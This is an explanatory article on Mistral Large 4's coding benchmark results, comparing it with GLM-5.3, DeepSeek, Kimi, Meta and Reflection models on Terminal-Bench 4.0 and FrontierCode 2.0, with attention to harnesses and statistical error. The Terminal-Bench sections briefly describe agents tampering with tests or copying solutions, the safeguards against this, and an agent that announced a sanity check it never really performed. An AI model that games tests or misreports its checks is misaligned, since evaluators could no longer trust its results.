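# Mistral Large 4's benchmark results against Chinese and Meta open-weight models

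## Mistral Large 4 and the open-weight models it was tested against

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from Mistral, an AI company founded in Paris in 2023. It takes in text and images and produces text, including code. It can also work as a coding agent, running commands and editing files itself to complete a programming job. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it under the terms of a licence. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stay on servers that their developers control, and customers' programs send requests to them through an API.

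Mistral called Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding" when it released the weights on 29 October 2026. Large 4 leads the next open-weight model by one percentage point on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 (41%, against 40% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3) and by 0.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0. Mistral describes it as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that benchmarks AI models. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German review of the release, found that Mistral's own figures only partly support its coding claim, and that several Chinese open-weight models are ahead on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index.

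### Design and training

Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral's documentation, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its parameters are in separate blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), whose title uses Mistral's nickname for the model, describes how the router picks 4 of 128 experts for each token, while one further expert processes every token. As a result, 49 billion parameters are active for each token, a little under 5% of the total.

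Some accounts, such as *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), give 52 billion instead of 49 billion. The higher number comes from the model card, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. As KIberblick explains, this number includes the embeddings and the output layer. The embeddings are a table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each incoming token. The output layer turns the model's final numbers into a probability for every token that could come next. The two figures describe the same model and do not contradict each other.

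All 1.05 trillion parameters have to fit in memory, so the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, far more than a desktop computer holds. The model can still be fast because the computation per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres, with text in more than 160 languages. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives a rounder figure of 4,000 GPUs and a training time of roughly two months. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan (*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026) that the cluster is in France and draws 10 megawatts, which he called a fraction of what competitors use.

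Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in two stages, and their scores are easy to mix up. On 6 October it opened a preview that developers could use through an API but could not download. The model then had three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring approaches more likely. For a coding task, the score can come from running the finished program against a set of tests. The weights that Mistral published on 29 October include this extra training. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% in the preview to 41% in the release, so preview scores do not describe the model that people can download.

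### The licence

Mistral released Large 4 under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. It allows people to use, change, further train and redistribute the model, including commercially. However, a company that sells access to models ("model as a service"), either itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4.

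According to KIberblick, a service falls under the licence's exception if outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs no extra licence to build Large 4 into particular functions of its own software, or to merely forward requests to a model somebody else runs. It is unclear whether the exception covers a product whose customers can write almost any prompt, because the licence doesn't specify how much control is too much. Maier concludes that Large 4 has open weights but is not open source in the strict sense.

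### The rival models

Most of the competing models are Chinese, and GLM-5.3, from Zhipu's international brand Z.ai, matters most for the coding claim. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but withheld the weights until 28 August because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters. A sister model, GLM-5.3 Flash, was out by 27 August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

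Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appear in the results. Mistral's FrontierCode 2.0 chart shows plain V4.1 Flash, while its charts for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Coding Agent Index and the Cyber Index show an update, "V4.1 Flash 1017". Going by DeepSeek's usual naming, the suffix stands for 17 October.

Two of the rivals are American. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Beam 1.0 is the first open-weight model from the startup Reflection AI, which published the weights a day after Meta published its own. Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) gives Beam's size as 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, which makes it the smallest of the models whose sizes appear below. If compute per token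 is proportional to active parameters, Large 4 needs about 2.1 times as much per token as Beam and about 1.2 times as much as Muse Spark Open.

All dates in the table are in 2026, and "by" marks a model that was already out on that date.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (active) | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.05 trillion (49 billion) | 6 October, as a preview | Open since 29 October, Mistral's own licence |
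| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | – | By 28 July | Open, Moonshot's own licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | About 750 billion | 14 August | Open since 28 August, Z.ai's own licence |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | – | By 27 August | Open, MIT licence |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | – | By 16 October | Open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | China | – | 17 October, going by its name | Open |
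| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | – | By 29 October | Open |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 816 billion (42 billion) | 15 October | Open since 15 October, Muse Model License |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States | 501 billion (23 billion) | 5 October, as an announcement | Open since 16 October, Apache 2.0 licence |

Like Mistral, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai restrict companies that host their models for others. Moonshot requires a separate agreement once such a company's group revenue reaches 20 million dollars. Meta sets its limit at the same sum, and products built on its model must also display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open". Z.ai requires firms with more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue to go through a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix.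 Mistral's licence has no revenue threshold, so even a small hosting company needs permission. The MIT and Apache licences of GLM-5.3 Flash and Beam contain no such limits.

Mistral's comparisons of 29 October do not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model from Moonshot. The day after Mistral published its weights, KIberblick reported that Moonshot planned to release the model by 4 November and that it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

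### What lies behind a score

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. The harness can change the outcome. For example, if a model's first repair fails, one harness might return the whole error log and another only the last twenty lines. If the useful line is near the top, the model may succeed only with the first harness.

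The effect also complicates real comparisons. Franzen traced an earlier DeepSeek model's 57% score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering jobs, to a run in the Codex harness. He found a different result on the test's public leaderboard when it showed the best published configurations. Both results may be correct because they measure different things, but a gap between two models means little if each ran in a different harness.

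Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. The release version of Large 4 has three levels, low, medium and high, with high as the default. Other developers divide the scale differently. For example, Mistral's chart of the Coding Agent Index lists Muse Spark Open at "xhigh". One model can have several scores on the same test because its results may vary with effort. At low effort, it might fix one bug immediately but miss a second that it would have found at high effort by working through the code for longer.

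The longer route uses more tokens, so it costs more. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. In Marshall's example, one model costs one dollar per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, for a total of 3 cents. A second model costs two dollars per million tokens but uses only 10,000 to fix the same bug, for a total of 2 cents.

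A benchmark is less useful if the models were trained on its answers. Many coding tasks come from public software projects, where the original bug fixes are available online. A model whose training data included a fix could reproduce it from memory. Some evaluators therefore keep their tasks or answers private, as the AI company Cognition does with FrontierCode 2.0. However, this prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes.

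Each of Artificial Analysis's three indexes is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. For the preview of Large 4, Mistral reported 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a body of code) and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With equal weights, these average to 49.8%, the figure Mistral gave for the preview's Coding Agent Index. Models with different strengths can have the same index. For example, a second model would match the preview's index if it scored ten points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and five points lower on each of the other two tests.

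### How much of a score is chance

Even with the same harness and the same effort, a score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a test in which each task counts as either solved or failed, it is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of tasks that the model solved and *n* is the number of tasks. The formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones.

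If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, *p* is 0.4, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24, and the standard error is the square root of 0.24/100, which is about 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of what the model would score on an unlimited number of such tasks, so the plausible range here is about 30% to 50%. Adding tasks narrows this range slowly, and with 400 tasks the standard error is still 2.4 points.

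Luck can shift the score on a small test considerably. The security benchmark Cybench has 40 exercises, and Mistral reported that the preview of Large 4 solved 93% of them. The standard error of that result is about 4 points, or between one and two exercises.

For benchmarks that give partial credit, the formula gives an upper bound on the standard error, because scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every task scores either 0 or 1. If a model scored 0.3 on half of 100 tasks and 0.5 on the other half, its average would again be 40%, but the standard error would be 1 point instead of 4.9. The bound also holds when an evaluator averages several attempts at each task, because a task that the model solves in two of three attempts then counts as two-thirds.

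Comparing two models requires a further correction because they usually face the same tasks. If a test happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, so the gap between them changes less. For example, if one model solved 50 of 100 tasks and another solved 45 of a separate 100, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be about 7 points. If they instead faced the same 100 tasks and both solved 42 of them, then the first model alone solved 8 and the second alone solved 3. Only those 11 tasks separate the two, and the standard error drops to 3.3 points. Calculating this smaller error requires the results for each task. A reader who has just the two overall percentages can calculate only the 7-point error, and will tend to overestimate the role of chance in the gap.

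## Terminal-Bench 4.0: the rise from 28% to 41%

Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can get work done in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computer science research, develops it with Stanford University and open-source contributors. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0, according to the Terminal-Bench team. The team thanks three companies with models on the leaderboard, OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai (the developer of GLM-5.3), for grants towards the leaderboard runs of version 4.0.

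### What a task looks like

Each task is a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. Docker is software that runs programs in a container, a sealed-off space with its own files and tools. The agent works inside the container until it finishes or runs out of time. The test script then marks the task as passed or failed, with no partial credit.

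One public task comes from the benchmark's first version, released in 2025, and is not part of 4.0. The agent receives a file from a Raman spectrometer, an instrument that shines a laser on a sample and records the scattered light. The sample is graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and the agent has to fit two of its characteristic peaks, G and 2D. Physicists expect these at wavenumbers near 1,580 and 2,700 cm⁻¹. The agent can go wrong because the file gives wavelengths in nanometres, which it has to convert to wavenumbers by dividing ten million by each value. In the file, the G peak is therefore near 6,330 nm and the 2D peak near 3,700 nm.

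The Terminal-Bench team describes an agent that tried to fit the peaks at the usual wavenumber positions without doing the necessary conversion. The fitting routine returned physically meaningless results, with negative heights or enormously wide peaks. The agent announced a sanity check on these results but still didn't notice the problem. Its code ran without errors, but it failed because it never looked properly at the data.

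Newer tasks are longer and more varied. An agent may have to hand in a database snapshot, a formal proof, a trained machine-learning model, a musical score or a design for a mechanical part. Before accepting a task, the team tests it with a frontier agent, an agent that tries to cheat and an "oracle" that runs the reference solution.

Agents can use the internet while working on a task, but their instructions forbid them to look up solutions. When an agent finishes, the harness copies its output into a separate container and runs the tests there. This makes the tests harder to tamper with and lets the team regrade old output after correcting a test, which is how version 4.1 came about.

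### Versions 4.0 and 4.1

Version 4.0 came out in August 2026 with 66 tasks, down from 74 in version 3.0. The team dropped two tasks that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also fixed 19 others and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

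When the first number in Terminal-Bench's version changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or their environments have changed and models must run again. When only the second number changes, only the grading has changed, so saved output can be regraded.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes Terminal-Bench 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with more reliable tests. The new version corrects some tests that rejected valid solutions. When grading requires running the agent's code, that code now runs in a separate process with restricted rights, so it has less chance to interfere with its own grade. Artificial Analysis switched to 4.1 in November and regraded its saved output, keeping the 4.0 result for any attempt the new tests could not grade.

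Mistral's figures of 29 October are all 4.0 scores. Comparing them with 4.1 scores would be a mistake, because repairs to a benchmark can change scores substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points, although the order of the agents hardly changed. The repairs in 4.1 were less extensive and left the instructions and environments unchanged.

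### Mistral's chart

The chart in Mistral's announcement of the weights shows Terminal-Bench 4.0 as one part of Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index.

| Model | Score | Equivalent in tasks, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, release version | 41% | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 31% | 20 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 28% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 21% | 14 |
| Muse Spark Open | 6% | 4 |
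| Beam 1.0 | 3% | 2 |

Mistral adds that the release version used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview, so the higher score did not come from writing more.

Mistral describes the source of the preview's 28% in two ways. The chart labels it "selfreported", but a footnote to Mistral's post of 6 October credits it to a private evaluation by Artificial Analysis "ahead of the harness' public launch". These could both be true if Artificial Analysis ran the test privately and did not publish the result, since Mistral would then be the only one reporting it.

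The 28.3% that Mistral reported in October is consistent with the footnote. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of the 66 tasks, and succeeding in 56 of those 198 attempts gives 28.3%. One, two, four or five attempts per task cannot produce that score. This suggests that the preview and the release version went through the same procedure, but it doesn't prove who ran the test, since Mistral could also have made three attempts per task.

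It is less certain which harness was used. Mistral's wording implies that the preview ran in one that was not yet public, and neither the footnote nor the chart identifies it. If its developer improved it between the two tests, part of the 13-point gain is due to those improvements.

### The lead and the gain against chance

Over 198 attempts, Large 4 succeeded one to three more times than GLM-5.3 and 25 or 26 more times than the preview. The counts are given as ranges because the percentages are rounded.

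How much chance matters depends on what the scores are supposed to show. If the question is only whether Large 4 would beat GLM-5.3 again on these same 66 tasks, the only source of chance is that a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard from a company that supports the benchmark with grants, gives GLM-5.3 a score of 41.8%, with a margin of 3.2 points for this variation. That run used the Claude Code harness at max effort. The percentages are consistent with five attempts per task, the number in the Terminal-Bench team's example command.

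If the margin is a 95% range, the standard error is about 1.6 points for five attempts and a little over 2 points for three. With three attempts each, the standard error of the gap between two equally variable models is about 3 points. Large 4's one-point lead is a third of that, so a second run could easily reverse it. The 13-point gain is more than four times that standard error, so luck on individual attempts is unlikely to explain it.

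The scores might differ on other terminal tasks of the same sort. The formula from the previous section gives a standard error of at most 6.1 points for Large 4's 41%, 6.0 for GLM-5.3's 40% and 5.5 for the preview's 28%. Treating the scores as independent, the standard error is 8.5 points for Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 and 8.2 for its gain over the preview. The 1-point lead is much smaller than its standard error. The 13-point gain is about 1.6 standard errors, which would normally leave some doubt, but the true standard error is smaller because the models shared the same tasks and made three attempts at each. A real improvement in this set-up is therefore likely, though its size on new tasks could be well above or below 13 points.

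Among the other open-weight models in the chart, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scores 10 points below Large 4. That gap would probably remain in a rerun but might shrink on new tasks. Kimi K3 scores 20 points below Large 4, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors even by the cautious calculation.

### A second run without the gain

Artificial Analysis, which also uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its Intelligence Index, reportedly scored the release version at 25% and the preview at about 27%. Both figures are unconfirmed. The written summary in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives scores only for the three leading models, which do not include Mistral's. If the figures are right, three more weeks of training raised the score by 13 points in one set-up but did not raise it in Artificial Analysis', where the apparent drop of 2 points is too small to count as a decline.

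| | Coding Agent Index run | Intelligence Index run |
|---|---|---|
| Release version | 41% | 25%, unconfirmed |
| Preview | 28% | About 27%, unconfirmed |
| Harness | Differs by model, unnamed for Large 4 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Reasoning effort | Unnamed in Mistral's chart | Unnamed in the reported figures |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 3 |
| Benchmark's time limit | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The number of attempts can't explain the difference, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also specifies three per task. Luck is also unlikely, because the release version's two scores on the same tasks are 16 points apart, more than five times the standard error estimated above for a rerun.

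Time limits are unlikely to have mattered, because although the Coding Agent Index gives zero to an attempt that runs out of time, Large 4 would have to be very slow in one of the harnesses to exceed eight hours. Output limits are a more realistic concern, since the Terminal-Bench team saw Claude Sonnet 5 fail some tasks by exceeding its output token limit. But such a limit should have hurt Large 4's wordier preview more than the release version, and the release version has the unexplained low score.

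The checks for cheating also don't explain why the Coding Agent Index run produced the higher score, because they can only lower a score. In that index, another AI agent reads the record of every successful attempt and gives it zero if the model copied a solution or tampered with the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German description of the rules in force from September, already includes this check.

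A difference in reasoning effort is still a possible explanation for the gap. Mistral's chart of the whole Coding Agent Index includes Large 4 at both medium and high effort. If the 41% came from high effort and the 25% from medium or low, some of the gap would reflect how long the model thought. Effort could explain the whole gap only if it barely affected the preview's score, or if the preview ran at similar effort levels both times.

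The harness is the most plausible cause of the rise. When Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the Intelligence Index, it moved to mini-SWE-agent, which it calls "a minimal, model-agnostic harness". That index compares models, so they all get the same plain tools. The Coding Agent Index compares pairs of model and harness, and a developer's own harness can offer tools and prompts that suit its model.

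Reinforcement learning could widen the difference. A model that practises thousands of tasks in one harness learns to solve problems, but it also learns that harness's conventions, such as how to call the editing tool and what an error message looks like, which help little elsewhere. If Mistral used its three extra weeks to train Large 4 in something close to the harness used for the 41%, one would expect a large gain there and none in mini-SWE-agent. This is a conjecture, but knowing the harness and effort behind each of the four scores would mostly settle it.

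### What other harness comparisons found

A 16-point difference is large compared with those found in research on harnesses. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran two models on the same 80 private tasks, each in its developer's own harness and in a neutral one called deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For Opus 4.8, the 95% range runs from a 10-point disadvantage for Anthropic's harness to a 7.5-point advantage.

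The average for Opus 4.8 combines opposite results on two kinds of task. It scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one on 61 tasks from real code repositories, but almost 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for others to test. GPT-5.5 showed no similar difference, partly because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

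These results make a 16-point harness effect credible on some kinds of task, but they can't show that one occurred here. Terminal-Bench's mix of tasks differs from both of Arjmandi's groups. Arjmandi tested neither Large 4 nor mini-SWE-agent, and deliberately included many tasks on which the two developers' own pairings had disagreed. The study also compared different models, while the puzzle with Large 4 is that the harness seems to matter for one version of the model and hardly at all for the version three weeks older.

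*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) comes closer, because mini-SWE-agent was one of its three harnesses. Liu and Han ran seven models and also repeated runs unchanged. Switching harnesses usually changed about as many task results as repeating a run did, and where they could put a limit on the difference, the limit was 2 to 5 points. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions, with OpenCode 8 to 9 points behind on one model and 14 points ahead on another. Large 4's reported gap would be slightly bigger than that.

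The length of the tasks may be part of the reason. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found large differences between harnesses when a model had little room for the history of its work, and mostly small ones when it had plenty. When room is short, a harness that keeps the useful parts of the history has an advantage over one that lets old output pile up. Terminal-Bench 4.0 produces a lot of history. GLM-5.3's run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard used 8.7 billion tokens, or about 26 million per attempt if each task was attempted five times, presumably with much of the text counted again at every step. Large 4's million-token limit may have left it room to spare, depending on how much of its history each harness passed on.

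The gap between harnesses has also changed between versions of GPT. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, with Terminus-2, which like mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. GPT models always did better in Codex CLI, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4. For Large 4, the gap would have grown in the newer version instead.

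Large 4 scored 41% in one particular harness. If the unconfirmed figure is correct, a company that runs the model in its own plain harness may get a score nearer 25%, so it should test the model in the harness it intends to use.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5.1

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis's Terminal-Bench 4.0 page with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. These scores come from the Intelligence Index run, so the matching figure for Large 4 is the reported 25%, which is 42 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Using Large 4's 41% instead would shrink the gap to 26 points, but it would mix results from two harnesses.

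Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5.1 reportedly scored 60.9%, but this score is also unconfirmed and the run is unnamed. The score doesn't fit Artificial Analysis's three attempts per task, because no whole number of successes out of 198 gives 60.9%. It matches 201 successes out of 330, which suggests a run with five attempts per task, like those on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The highest entry there is Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, in Claude Code at max effort. The nearest available comparison among the open-weight models is GLM-5.3's 41.8%. Large 4 has no entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

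## Code quality: FrontierCode 2.0 and blind human comparisons

Terminal-Bench checks whether an agent's work passes tests, so messy code that passes gets the same mark as tidy code. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published on 27 October 2026, also grades the code itself. In its 132 tasks, agents make changes to real open-source projects, and Cognition designed the grading to show whether a project's maintainers would accept ("merge") the change. Mistral also had human graders compare Large 4's code with its rivals' in blind tests with Surge AI, which supplies annotators to AI developers.

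### What the agent has to work out for itself

In each task, an agent works alone in a container to resolve one issue in a copy of a project, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers the previous version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger and more varied tasks, including security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

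FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately short. Cognition contrasts them with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. That prompt specifies which version of NetworkX the results must match, requires the new code to be 5,000 times faster, and includes a warning that Python treats 1 and True as equal. A FrontierCode prompt leaves the agent to infer much more from the project, such as which existing functions to reuse and what a useful test would look like.

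FrontierCode 2.0 includes criteria for thoroughness. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of a program without knowing that a neighbouring part has the same bug. The user would presumably want both fixed, so an agent that repairs only the reported bug can lose marks or fail.

Cognition says the criteria cover only what an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the existing code. That is its answer to the objection that such an agent did exactly what the prompt asked. For the first version of the benchmark, Cognition's researchers also solved a random sample of tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading was fair.

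### From a maintainer's judgement to a score

FrontierCode uses software to grade each attempt against standards that more than 20 open-source developers wrote beforehand, spending over 40 hours on each task. No maintainer reviews the finished change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) explains the method for the first version, and version 2.0 keeps most of it. The maintainer divides the criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. Each criterion has a weight, but an attempt that fails any blocker scores zero.

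One example task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. Even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output, the function must put "warning:" in front of each message and send it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems.

An attempt at such a task can go through several kinds of check. The grading software adds the maintainer's hidden tests to the project and runs them to see whether the warnings appear correctly. It also builds the project, runs its style checks, and runs the agent's own tests on the original code. Those tests must fail there, because a test that passes without the change doesn't show whether the change worked. Another check is for edits to files that the agent had no reason to touch. A language model also reads the change and compares it with the maintainer's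 written criteria.

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed a blocker on this task. When a warning ran over several lines, the model sent only the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest directly to standard error. A user would see the same text either way, but if the maintainers later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made the proper use of LOG_WARNING a blocker, so this solution scores zero. If it had been a non-blocker, the same flaw would only have lowered the score.

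Hidden tests can also reject a correct solution, for example because it gives a function a different name from the one used in the tests. Cognition therefore uses a language model to adapt some tests to the agent's solution before running them. The task writers also tested their own grading by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and by checking that an unusual but correct one would pass. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

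The resulting standard may be stricter than the one maintainers apply in daily work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in those original changes, so some of them might fail the benchmark. One advantage is that a model can't count on passing by reproducing a public fix from its training data.

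Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives the scale the firm uses for its own runs. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocker and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, depending on the non-blockers. If a model fails a blocker on two of its three attempts at a task and scores 85% on the third, its task score is about 28%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so a model with a score of 20% passed every blocker on between 20% and 29% of its attempts.

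Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of these models, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, by citing its score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0, however, SWE-2 scores 23.9%, behind Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0, all of which it had beaten on version 1.1. Cognition also has no obvious reason to prefer Large 4 to DeepSeek's model, Large 4's closest rival in Mistral's chart.

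### A lead of half a task

In Mistral's chart of FrontierCode 2.0, the release version of Large 4 ranks first among six open-weight models. The table adds the number of tasks each score represents, Large 4's lead, and the standard error of that lead. The standard errors come from the formula in the first section and treat the scores as independent, so they are probably too high.

| Model | Score | Equivalent in tasks, out of 132 | Large 4's lead, in points | Standard error of the lead |
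|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 26.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 25.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 23.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 22.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14.2% | 18.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Beam 1.0 | 2.9% | 3.8 | 16.8 | 3.8 |

Large 4's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is worth about half a task, less than a tenth of its standard error if their scores are treated as independent. The true standard error is smaller because both models faced the same tasks, but it is very unlikely to be small enough to make the lead meaningful. Even if the models got identical results on 122 tasks, and on each of the other ten one got full marks and the other got zero, the standard error would still be about 2.4 points, six times the lead. The result is therefore very weak evidence about which of the top two is better.

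Large 4's leads over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are also well within one standard error. GLM-5.3 Flash is a little more than one standard error behind, which is weak evidence of a real difference at best. Only Beam is clearly behind Large 4.

Mistral credits the chart to Cognition, and the 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matches the score in Cognition's own post. Kimi K3, however, has 17.3% in Mistral's chart and 17.7% in Cognition's post from two days earlier. A rerun or a grading correction could easily cause this 0.4-point difference, but Large 4 leads DeepSeek by the same amount, so a similar adjustment could remove that lead.

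Cognition wrote on 27 October that open models had a lot of room for improvement on FrontierCode 2.0, and that Western open models had even more. Beam's score of 2.9% fits that description, but Large 4 scores about as well as the Chinese models in the chart.

### The same benchmark in Stirrup

Artificial Analysis also runs FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index and has since become part of its Coding Agent Index. For the Intelligence Index, each model gets three attempts at every task in Stirrup, the firm's own harness. Among the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored highest, with 28% at max effort. That is almost 9 points more than the plain V4.1 Flash scored in Cognition's results.

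| Model | Cognition's results, including Mistral's chart | Artificial Analysis's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | – | 28% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | – |

Artificial Analysis announced these results two days before Mistral released the weights and did not include a score for Large 4. Its later Intelligence Index score for the model averages nine benchmarks, including FrontierCode, so the FrontierCode result can't be worked out from it. Large 4 would need more than 28% to lead in Stirrup, over 8 points above its score in Mistral's chart.

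DeepSeek's higher score probably isn't due to luck on individual attempts. If Cognition still gives each model five attempts per task, as it did for the first version, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most 2.7 points. The observed difference is about three times that.

Reasoning effort is also an unlikely explanation. Artificial Analysis ran DeepSeek's model at max effort, while Cognition reports each model's best result across the effort levels it tried. Unless Cognition did not test max effort, the 19.3% is at least as high as the model's score at that setting.

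The Stirrup harness does not seem to make the benchmark easier in general, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score within a point of their results in Cognition's post. It could still suit DeepSeek's model unusually well, but Liu and Han found few such pairings in their comparisons.

The model update is therefore the most plausible cause. Further training can raise coding scores quickly, as it apparently did for Large 4 in one of its Terminal-Bench set-ups. But Cognition may have tested the updated model and left the suffix 1017 out of its table. In that case both runs used the same model, and the harness would be the most likely cause. Running the plain V4.1 Flash in Stirrup would settle the question, because a score near 19% would point to the update and one near 28% to the harness.

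Large 4's lead therefore holds only in Cognition's results, and there it is too small to distinguish from a tie. If the update explains the difference, Mistral compared Large 4 with an outdated version of V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis already listed V4.1 Flash 1017 as a model with released weights two days before Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral used the newer version in its charts of Artificial Analysis's results, but it may have had to use plain V4.1 Flash for FrontierCode because Cognition's post included only that version.

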